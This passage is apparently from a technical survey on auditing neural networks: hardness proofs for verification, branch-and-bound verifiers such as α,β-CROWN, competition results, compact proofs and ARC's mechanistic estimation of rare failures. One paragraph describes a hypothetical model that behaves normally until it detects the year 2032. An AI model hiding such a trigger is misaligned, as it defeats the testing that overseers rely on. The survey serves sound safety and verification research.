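To recover the first digit, the network uses a function that equals 1 up to ½, rises steadily to 3 between ½ and ¾, and stays at 3 from there. At 0.453125 the function gives 1. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting that digit leaves 0.8125, for which the function gives 3. Repeating the step leaves 0.25, for which it gives 1. Using the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the encodings that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the function can rise inside that gap. Ordinary binary would not work, because the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions.

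The network then uses these bits to test a logical formula. In the standard version of satisfiability, a formula is a list of clauses, and a clause is satisfied when at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "the second variable is true". The network carries two numbers from layer to layer, the input $x$ and a flag $p$ that starts at 0, and uses a third unit for arithmetic. At the start of each clause, it replaces $p$ with $\tfrac34 + \tfrac{p}{4}$. It then reads the digits of $x$ in turn and moves each one to the end of the number, so $x$ is back to its original value after the last one. When it reaches the first digit that satisfies the clause, it subtracts $\tfrac34$ from $p$.

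Suppose the first clause is "the first, second or third variable is true", and the second is "the first is false, the second is true, or the third is false". With the bits 1, 0, 1, the first clause raises the flag to ¾ and the first digit brings it back to 0. The second clause raises it to ¾ again, but no digit satisfies it, so the output is ¾. With the bits 1, 1, 1, the input is 0.328125, the bits satisfy both clauses, and the output is 0. Dividing $p$ by 4 at each new clause preserves the record of earlier failures, so the output is zero only if every clause is satisfied. A fast test for a zero output would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

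Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode nothing. For example, the first base-4 digit of 0.6 is 2, and encodings use only the digits 1 and 3. To stop such inputs from producing a zero by accident, Bournez and colleagues add a small subnetwork that removes a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends any other number to 1, where it stays. After $n$ rounds, only the $2^n$ encodings would give zero. A ReLU network must replace this rule's two jumps with steep ramps, which create some false zeros close to shorter encodings. Before the network tests the clauses, a filter moves inputs near these false zeros to points close to complete encodings. A fourth unit carries the result of the encoding check to the end, where the network adds it to the number of unsatisfied clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, some input gives an output of zero. Otherwise the output is at least ½ everywhere in the interval.

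The same construction shows that computing how often a network fails can be hard. Each encoded input that gives zero corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment, so counting these inputs is #P-complete at width 3, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any formula. The exact failure rate over uniformly chosen encodings is this count divided by $2^n$. The result applies only to encoded inputs. Over the whole interval, the filter sends many inputs to the same encoding, so the correspondence is no longer one-to-one, and the complexity of counting there is open.

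*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) goes further by applying one width-4 network repeatedly to its own output, as in a recurrent network or a neural controller that acts at every time step. It stores the tape of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in the same two base-4 digits, with the roles of 0 and 1 reversed. It then builds a network that simulates the machine exactly when applied repeatedly. One of the four numbers becomes positive as soon as the simulation reaches an invalid digit, and stays positive.

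The problem is now to decide whether any starting point in one region reaches another region within $T$ steps. If the verifier's running time may grow polynomially with $T$, the problem is NP-complete. If it may grow polynomially only with the number of digits in $T$, the problem is NEXP-complete and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. These results hold with only four variables per step, whereas a cutset of four binary variables would be trivial.

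### How much depends on precision

These proofs pack more and more information into a fixed number of variables, which requires increasingly precise arithmetic. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. With $b$ bits per number and width $w$, a layer has at most $2^{bw}$ states. An auditor can work back from the output, marking the states of each layer that lead to a bad result, at a cost of about

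$$2^{bw} \text{ states per layer}.$$

For four 8-bit numbers, this is about 4.3 billion states, which is practical. Working forward and counting the inputs that reach each state would also give an exact failure rate. When $b$ and $w$ are both fixed, the work grows in proportion to the depth, so the problem is no longer hard at constant width. A network with one 16-bit input is even simpler to audit, because the auditor can run it on all 65,536 inputs.

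The precision in the proof is well beyond ordinary hardware. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, Bournez and colleagues make their steep ramps

$$4^{-(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)}$$

wide. Three variables and two clauses already give $2^{-52}$, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in standard 64-bit arithmetic. With 20 variables and 80 clauses the width is $2^{-19444}$. The encodings themselves are less demanding, but neighbouring ones can be as little as $2 \cdot 4^{-n}$ apart, so their precision also has to grow with the number of variables.

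Accepting a small error in the output doesn't remove the difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* also covers a version in which the verifier only has to distinguish outputs near the bad region from outputs clearly farther away. This version is still NP-complete at width 6, for ReLU and for most common smooth replacements. But the tolerance applies only to the final output. Inside the simulation, each shift of the tape multiplies a number and any error in it by 4, so an error of $2^{-16}$ grows to 1 after eight shifts.

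The argument from precision is of little use to auditors of large networks, because a layer of 4,096 units with 16-bit numbers has up to $2^{65536}$ states. Wide networks are also hard without any packing, since older NP-hardness proofs use one unit for each logical variable.

A stronger reason for optimism is that all of these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs are built by hand to represent difficult formulas, and the proofs don't imply that training produces networks like them. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet solvers handle very large practical formulas. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm note that their analysis doesn't explain how verification programs behave on trained networks. They expect the problem to become easier if a network never increases the distance between two inputs, because such a network could not magnify the later digits of an encoding. They also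 suggest measuring difficulty by the number of units that can still be either on or off for the inputs in question, since this number affects practical verifiers more than width or depth does. Neither suggestion shows that trained networks are easy to audit, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Networks with few inputs

Another possible source of simplicity is a small number of inputs. A controller might read only five sensors, even if it has thousands of internal units. An auditor could list all the activation patterns (combinations of on and off ReLU units) that occur, and solve the linear formula that holds in each. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ units, the number of linear regions is at most of order

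$$n^{hd}.$$

For fixed $d$ and $h$, this running time is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent quickly makes it impractical. One hidden layer of 1,000 units gives a bound of order $10^9$ with three inputs and $10^{30}$ with ten. A much better algorithm would take time $f(d)$ multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Its running time could still grow very fast with the number of inputs, but each additional unit would add little. Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable.

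Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm of this kind exists for verification. They prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer. W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. With $h$ hidden layers the problem is W[$h$]-hard, so it is at least as hard as everything in a class that is believed to grow with $h$. The proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another in a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours. It turns this into a question about a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to $k$, so a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would also find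 such groups quickly.

The proof also gives a lower bound on running time. If satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis states, then listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. For deep networks, the problem is NP-hard even with only one input, and it is also hard in the parameterized sense as the number of layers grows.

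Nor does the difficulty come from oddly shaped input regions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of permitted inputs that contains some small ball. (A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.)

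The same paper contains a case in which fixing a few units does work. A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which is true if the weight vectors of the units that are on span all $d$ input directions in every region. The algorithm looks for a region where they don't. At each step, a theorem about convex sets guarantees a list of at most $d + 1$ units, at least one of which must be on in any region still worth searching. The algorithm tries each unit on the list, fixes it as on, and repeats. Each fixed unit adds a new direction, so at most $d$ of them are needed, and the search has about

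$$(d+1)^d$$

cases. With three inputs that is 64, however many units the layer has, and the conclusion covers every input. Unfortunately this doesn't extend to deeper networks. Froese and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, deciding injectivity is no longer fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, under the same kind of assumption.

### Independences that the diagram does not show

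Deterministic rules often create independences that don't appear as missing arrows in the diagram, so treewidth and cutset size don't reflect them. For example, fixing all 4,096 inputs of the 32-layer network determines every other unit, although a loop cutset of the diagram needs 126,945 variables. Auditing the network this way means running it on every possible input, which takes $2^{4096}$ runs if the inputs are binary.

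Other independences depend on the particular rules or weights. In the earlier network with a random bit $x$ and two units that copy it, knowing one copy determines both $x$ and the other copy. Since neither is still uncertain, they are independent given the first copy, even though an arrow connects them. Two paths can also cancel. If two units both compute $\max(0, x)$ and the output is the first minus the second, the output is always zero, even though the diagram has two paths to it from the input.

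Larger networks can have the same property on a useful scale. If the weight matrix between two layers of 4,096 units has rank 10, all its rows are linear combinations of the same ten rows, and the second layer depends on the first only through ten weighted sums. Those sums are a separating set, although the diagram shows every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the other. Because the sums are real numbers, an auditor can't list all their possible values and still has to find some simple structure in how the later layers use them.

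The rules can also exclude most of the cases. A hundred ReLU units in one layer have $2^{100}$ combinations of on and off states, about $10^{30}$. If the layer has only two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most

$$1 + 100 + \binom{100}{2} = 5{,}051$$

regions. At most 5,051 combinations can therefore occur on more than a boundary line, and an auditor could check them all.

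Finding such structure can be as hard as the original problem. Bournez and colleagues slightly modify their width-4 network so that its output is zero on the whole interval if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches ¼ for some input if it is satisfiable. An algorithm that could always tell whether this output depends on the input would solve satisfiability. An auditor can still look for easily recognised independences, such as those from a low-rank weight matrix or a unit that is off throughout the permitted region, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

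### Would a large Bayesian network be easier to audit?

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a large Bayesian network would be easier to inspect than a neural network. Those who favour Bayesian networks argue that any structure that limits how a system computes its answers leaves less room for dangerous computation. A Bayesian network has a known inference algorithm that combines many local constraints. Discovering that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on an enormous hidden model would be major progress in interpretability, even if the model remained obscure. With an explicit Bayesian network, researchers know from the start that the system works this way.

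Sceptics reply that a large Bayesian network may contain thousands of nodes with no readable meaning. They also point out that it is uneven to compare a neural network alone with a Bayesian network and its inference algorithm. As diagrams, both are circuits that restrict computation by letting each node interact directly with only some of the others.

The sceptics are right that the format alone can't make a system easy to audit, because every feedforward neural network is already a Bayesian network with tables of zeros and ones, as the translation at the start of this section shows. The medical networks in the previous section are readable because their nodes stand for diseases and findings, and they allow exact inference because their treewidth is moderate. A large network learned from data might have neither advantage. It would then need approximate inference, so an auditor would have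 to check the approximation's errors as well as the model.

Knowing the inference algorithm does help an auditor of a Bayesian network, who can tell which numbers are assumptions about the world and which are intermediate results of inference. A neural network's weights don't come with that distinction. How much this helps depends on whether a Bayesian network could match a neural network's abilities while keeping named variables and sparse connections. If matching them required thousands of densely connected hidden variables, the auditor would know the inference algorithm but couldn't run it exactly or interpret most of its results.

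## Proving bounds by splitting on internal states

Programs that prove properties of neural networks condition on whether ReLU units are on or off, but they rarely try every combination. They first compute rough bounds on the output, and split on a unit's state only where those bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds. The search can end with most units' states still not fixed, so these programs can handle networks with far too many units for cutset conditioning.

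### Why fixed units leave a linear problem

Take a ReLU network with two hidden layers, and fix every unit as on or off. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For every input with that activation pattern, the output is

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3.$$

All the matrices are constants, so the formula multiplies out to $f(x) = Ax + c$, an affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

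The inputs that share the pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per unit, because each unit's weighted sum is affine in $x$ once the states in earlier layers are fixed. Finding the largest output for the pattern therefore means maximising a linear function subject to these inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If no input satisfies all the inequalities, the pattern can't occur and can be discarded.

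Fixing only some of the units helps too. Each fixed unit adds an inequality that shrinks the set of possible inputs, which may leave other units with only one possible state. Like cutset conditioning, the method never creates an internal state that no input produces, and its cases together cover the whole permitted region.

### A network with two units

The function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 2,$$

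is small enough to bound by hand. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 2. An output of 2 would require the first unit to be at 2 while the second is at 0. But the first unit reaches 2 only at $x = 2$, where the second is at 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same input.

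Splitting on both units gives the exact answer:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | $0$ | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | $x - (x - 1) = 1$ | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The true maximum is 1, and only three of the four patterns are feasible.

A better way of computing bounds makes some of this splitting unnecessary. Instead of an interval, it encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. Between −1 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the line that joins its endpoints, $\tfrac23(x+1)$. The second unit never falls below $\alpha(x-1)$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

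$$f(x) \le \tfrac23(x+1) - \alpha(x-1).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side still reaches 2 somewhere in the interval. With $\alpha = \tfrac23$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $\tfrac43$, which proves without any splitting that the output never exceeds 1.5.

To prove a limit of 1.1, the program has to split. If the first unit is off, the output is at most 0, because the second unit can only lower it. If the first unit is on, its output is $x$, and choosing $\alpha = 1$ gives $f(x) \le x - (x-1) = 1$. One split is enough, even though the second unit is still undecided when the first unit is on.

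### Branch and bound

The general procedure is called branch and bound. It keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the full input region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds prove the property, close the case. If some input in the case violates the property, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit and add two new cases to the list, one with the unit on and one with it off.

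When the list is empty, the property holds for every permitted input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verifier sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are valid, and complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time. A verifier that uses only bounds can be sound but is incomplete. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, since fixing every unit reduces a case to a linear program.

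The search can still need exponentially many cases, as the hardness results of Froese and colleagues suggest. But a program that stops early has a valid bound, which is the loosest one among the cases so far. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) used early stopping to prove that image classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. It succeeded on more images than a method based on semidefinite programming, which usually has the tightest bounds, and took about a thousandth of the time.

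Some verifiers split the range of an input instead of the state of a unit. This works well for a network with five inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would create $2^{3072}$ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

### Using a split and choosing the next one

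After a split, the verifier must use the new inequality when it recomputes the bounds. Solving a linear program for every case works, but it is slow. β-CROWN instead adds the inequality to the bound with an adjustable weight.

Suppose that the program splits the example on the second unit instead of the first. When the second unit is on, its output is $x - 1$, and the earlier line for the first unit gives

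$$f(x) \le \tfrac23(x+1) - (x-1).$$

This bound is 2 at $x = -1$, although that input doesn't belong to the case. Every input that does belong has $x - 1 \ge 0$, so adding $\beta(x-1)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only raise the right-hand side and keeps the bound valid:

$$f(x) \le \tfrac23(x+1) - (x-1) + \beta(x-1).$$

At $\beta = \tfrac13$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound falls to $\tfrac43$. Here $\beta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to include a constraint in an optimisation problem. Each split unit has its own multiplier, which the program adjusts by gradient steps, as it does the slopes $\alpha$. The calculation is mostly matrix products, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

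When the second unit is off, the same method gives $\tfrac43$ again. Splitting on the second unit therefore leaves the bound at $\tfrac43$, whereas splitting on the first unit lowered it to 1. Splitting on the second unit also gives a bound of 1 if we use the inequality to narrow the range of inputs. If $x - 1 \ge 0$, the input lies between 1 and 2, so the first unit must be on and the output is exactly 1. In the off case, $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the output is again at most 1. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds a step of this kind to α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around β-CROWN. The step removes inputs that the constraints rule out and then tightens the bounds on the units. The α,β-CROWN team reports that on one set of control problems, this reduced both the number of cases and the running time by more than half.

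Verifiers choose splits by heuristic, because the most helpful split isn't known in advance. One common rule uses a quick calculation, such as interval arithmetic, to estimate how much each candidate would improve the bounds, and picks the best. A lookahead rule computes the full bounds for both sides of a few promising candidates before choosing one. Each choice takes longer, but there may be far fewer cases to solve. If the bounds already prove the property on one side, the verifier can also fix the unit in the other state for the rest of that case.

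NeuralSAT, another verifier, learns from contradictions, a technique borrowed from satisfiability solvers. In the example, the first unit can't be off while the second is on. Once a verifier finds this, it can store the rule and skip every later case that breaks it.

### Results from the verification competition

Researchers compare these programs every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the programs themselves on rented cloud computers, with common file formats for networks and properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, held in Lisbon. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give detailed scores for the previous round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

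The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in every round since 2021. In the main track it answered 2,575 of about 2,700 queries, or 95 per cent, but 1,080 of those queries were about two tiny text classifiers. Its results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Weights | Input numbers | Time limit per query | Proved | Counter­example found | Share solved |
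|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | under 2 min on average | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | under 2 min on average | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
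| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | up to 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The averages follow from a rule that limits each benchmark to six hours in total. A counterexample counts as a solution, so a "solved" query does not necessarily mean that the network satisfies the property being checked.

Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark's ten properties in 2017 together with Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 queries within 116 seconds each.

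The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of the VGG-16 queries. Some of these queries allow only one pixel to change, and a small change to the input can leave most units with only one possible state. The relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to have more undecided units. These networks have at most 625,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN solved only 78 per cent of the queries and the next best tool solved 35 per cent. This fits the suggestion in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the number of undecided units matters more than width or depth.

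The tools sometimes succeed even on problems that are hard in the worst case. One benchmark encodes random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 queries. SobolBox, which relies mainly on sampling, solved 10 and received 33 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers.

Most of the image queries concern a small neighbourhood of one image. A proof covers every possible image in that neighbourhood, but none outside it. Some control benchmarks cover a wider range of inputs. In cersyve, for example, the property has to hold throughout the state space of a controlled system. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve queries, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

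A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of the 50 queries, while two other tools claimed proofs for 12 and 18 of the same queries. Because of rounding errors, a counterexample that works on one computer may fail on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they marked 19 of the 190 proofs that the tool NNV claimed for CIFAR-100 as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues suggest eventually requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

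### Adding up the probability of settled cases

Branch and bound can also answer the question of how often a network fails. Whenever the algorithm settles a case, it adds the case's probability to one of two totals. If $S$ is the total for cases with no bad output and $B$ the total for cases with only bad outputs, then

$$B \le P(\text{bad}) \le 1 - S.$$

Boetius and colleagues apply this idea to boxes of inputs instead of activation patterns. For many distributions, the probability of a box has a simple formula, while the set of inputs that produce a given activation pattern can have a complicated shape.

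The two-input network from the first section illustrates their method, with $n_1 = \max(0, 2x_1)$, $n_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = -n_1 + n_2$, where an output of −0.5 or less is bad. The algorithm first cuts the range of $x_1$ at 0. In the left half both units are off and the output is 0, so half the inputs are safe. It then cuts the right half at $x_1 = \tfrac12$, but cannot yet classify either part as safe or bad. Next it cuts the box where $x_1$ is at least ½ at $x_2 = \tfrac12$. In the upper part, which contains one-eighth of the inputs, $n_1$ is at least 1 and $n_2$ is at most ½, so every output is bad. After three cuts, the failure probability lies between 0.125 and 0.5, and the true value is 23/64, or about 0.36. Further cuts bring the bounds closer together.

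These bounds hold with certainty, unlike a confidence interval from random sampling, and a user can stop the algorithm once the bounds are tight enough. To tighten them quickly, the algorithm always works on the open boxes with the most probability. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability, provided that outputs exactly on the boundary between good and bad have probability zero.

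An auditor might use the algorithm to check fairness, for example to prove that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for advantaged ones. The algorithm bounds the probabilities that make up the ratio of the two acceptance rates, and tightens the bounds until the ratio is certainly above or below 0.8. In some of the tests, the distribution of applicants came from a Bayesian network.

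On an older fairness benchmark, whose networks have one hidden layer of one or two units, the algorithm solved four more problems within 15 minutes than an earlier tool, FairSquare. On the problems both solved, the algorithm's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with a published time of 33 minutes for another method. Boetius and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, so better hardware would probably help.

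They also built a harder benchmark from income data, with one to eight input variables. The algorithm solved seven of the eight problems within an hour. The networks had up to 10,000 hidden units, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands of inputs.

Like cutset conditioning, the method also needs a known distribution of inputs, and its bounds are certain only for that distribution.

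### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to handle many inputs together without splitting unit by unit. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then constructed different proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, discusses the results in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

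The longest proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, it has to check $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. The shortest proof states only that the accuracy is at least zero. Other proofs fall between these extremes. Using more of the network's structure makes them shorter for a given bound, or gives a better bound for a given length.

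Suppose the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof could then group the inputs by three numbers: the largest, the one in the last position, and the most damaging of the rest. For each group, it would check whether the network still gives the right answer, assuming that the most damaging number fills all the remaining positions. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ groups, one sixty-fourth of the number of possible inputs. But the assumed case can be worse than the actual input, so some inputs that the network handles correctly will fail the check, and the proven accuracy will be lower than the true accuracy.

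In practice, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC attributes this to small interactions between parts of the network that are unrelated to its main mechanism. These interactions appear in a proof as error terms. They have no pattern that can be described briefly, so a short proof has to use the worst-case value for each one.

A worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose 1,000 error terms each equal 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 10. If their signs are independent and random, their sum is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$. A proof can't use the smaller figure without showing that no input makes the signs line up, and proving that something has no pattern is notoriously difficult. For example, mathematicians expect the digits of π to behave like random digits but have never proved it.

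The same problem affects proofs about a few selected components. In ARC's example, a curve-detecting unit in an image network receives a strong signal from an earlier curve detector. Someone who analyses only that connection can't guarantee that the later unit will respond to curves, because a third unit might cancel the signal. To rule this out, the proof has to bound the effect of every other unit that feeds into the later one.

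ARC concludes that provable guarantees are not a workable long-term goal for large networks. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing an alternative, in which an auditor estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. On the same small transformer, ARC's estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, although it carries no guarantee. The experiment shows that knowing the main mechanism is not enough to prove a tight bound, since the remaining errors can weaken the bound even in a very small transformer, but it can't establish that short proofs are impossible for large networks.

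### Obstacles to covering language models

The benchmark in the 2025 competition closest to a language model was the pair of vision transformers. They have two or three layers, with three attention heads, and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, deliberately made the networks small and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks have fewer than 80,000 weights, while large language models have billions. The queries allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The team had removed queries that a simple bound could settle and most of those with counterexamples, so the 62.5 per cent that α,β-CROWN solved is its success rate on moderately hard cases.

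Attention is a problem for this method in networks of any size. An attention head computes a score for each position by multiplying two activation vectors that both depend on the input, then uses an exponential function to turn the scores into weights. So the output is not a linear function of the input, even if every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off. A verifier can bound the attention weights above and below with linear functions and split their ranges into smaller intervals, but no finite list of states makes the calculation exactly linear.

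The inputs are also hard to describe. A query about an image can allow each pixel to vary within an interval, but a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Replacing them with a continuous box of token vectors would make the bounds easy to state, but many points in the box would correspond to no text, and a counterexample at such a point might be irrelevant.

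The safeNLP benchmark avoids some of these difficulties by verifying only a small part of a language system. A language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each such sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their vectors. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 433 of the 1,080 boxes, and found a wrong answer in each of the other 647. The proofs cover only the classifier, and the language model may place a new paraphrase outside the box.

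Finally, the auditor needs a property that can be written as a formula. This is simple for ACAS Xu, because the network has five outputs, one for each turn advisory, and a property can state which advisories it must not choose. No comparable formula defines harmful medical advice. An auditor could use a second network to classify the answers, but would have to verify both networks together, and any mistake in the classifier would become a mistake in the property. A language model also writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back as input, so a guarantee about a whole answer has to cover a long chain of these steps.

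## Estimating how often a network fails without sampling it

An auditor who only wants a failure rate can estimate the small interactions inside a network, whereas a proof must assume the worst value for each one. The calculation starts from the input distribution, approximates the distribution of each layer's activations, and assumes that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. On wide networks with random weights, this can be far more accurate than running the network on random inputs with the same amount of arithmetic. Nobody has yet shown the same for trained networks in general, and a single missed dependency can make an estimate wrong by a factor of billions.

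### Why sampling misses rare failures

If a failure has probability $p$, an estimate from $N$ random runs has a typical relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Estimating a probability of one in a million with an error of about 10 per cent takes 100 million runs. After 65,536 runs without a failure, an auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 22,000.

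*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This failure would be rare in a test today, because hardly any prompt would suggest that date, but it could become common in 2032, when a large share of prompts might.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes using such estimates in training as well. A detector would classify the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers would train the model to make catastrophic outputs less likely. If they relied on sampling and no sampled input led to a catastrophic output, there would be no failure for training to correct.

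### Presuming independence

ARC calls its alternative to sampling "mechanistic estimation". It has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the rule by estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The sampling estimate is the average score of $m$ random numbers. The mechanistic estimate starts at zero, on the presumption that about half the scores are +1 and that one score gives no information about another. It then adds the sum of the $m$ checked scores, divided by $2^{30}$ instead of $m$. If a thousand checked numbers all scored +1, the sampling estimate would be 1 and the mechanistic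 estimate about one in a million.

That looks unreasonable after a thousand identical scores. ARC thinks such a pattern must have a structural explanation, and that the estimate should change once somebody supplies it. This starting assumption is called the presumption of independence. It is not a theorem. Nobody has proved it for these scores, although it would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis.

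### Carrying a distribution through the layers

For neural networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation, which describes each layer's activations by a list of summary numbers. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order cumulants are the covariances,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y) = E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y],$$

which measure whether two activations tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of an activation with itself is its variance. The third-order cumulant is the part of $E[XYZ]$ that means and covariances don't account for:

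$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] - E[X]E[Y]E[Z] - E[X]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) - E[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) - E[Z]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

A higher-order cumulant of several variables is also zero if some of them are independent of the rest, so setting it to zero is a way to presume independence. In a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve and its versions for several variables), every cumulant above the second order is zero.

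The calculation proceeds as follows:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Pass them through the weight matrix $W$. This step is exact. The means $m$ become $Wm$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W \Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, and a table of third-order cumulants needs three copies of $W$.
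3. Pass them through the nonlinear function, which usually requires an approximation. If a unit's weighted sum is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean after a ReLU is $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. Similar formulas give the covariances, and further terms correct for higher cumulants.
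4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the mean of the output. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this mean is the failure probability.

A small example shows why the covariances matter. A network has one standard Gaussian input $x$, two units $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the output $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$. Each unit has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If the units were independent, their difference would have variance 0.682, and the estimated mean of the output would be 0.329. But the units are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.159. Including it raises the variance of the difference to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, the exact value.

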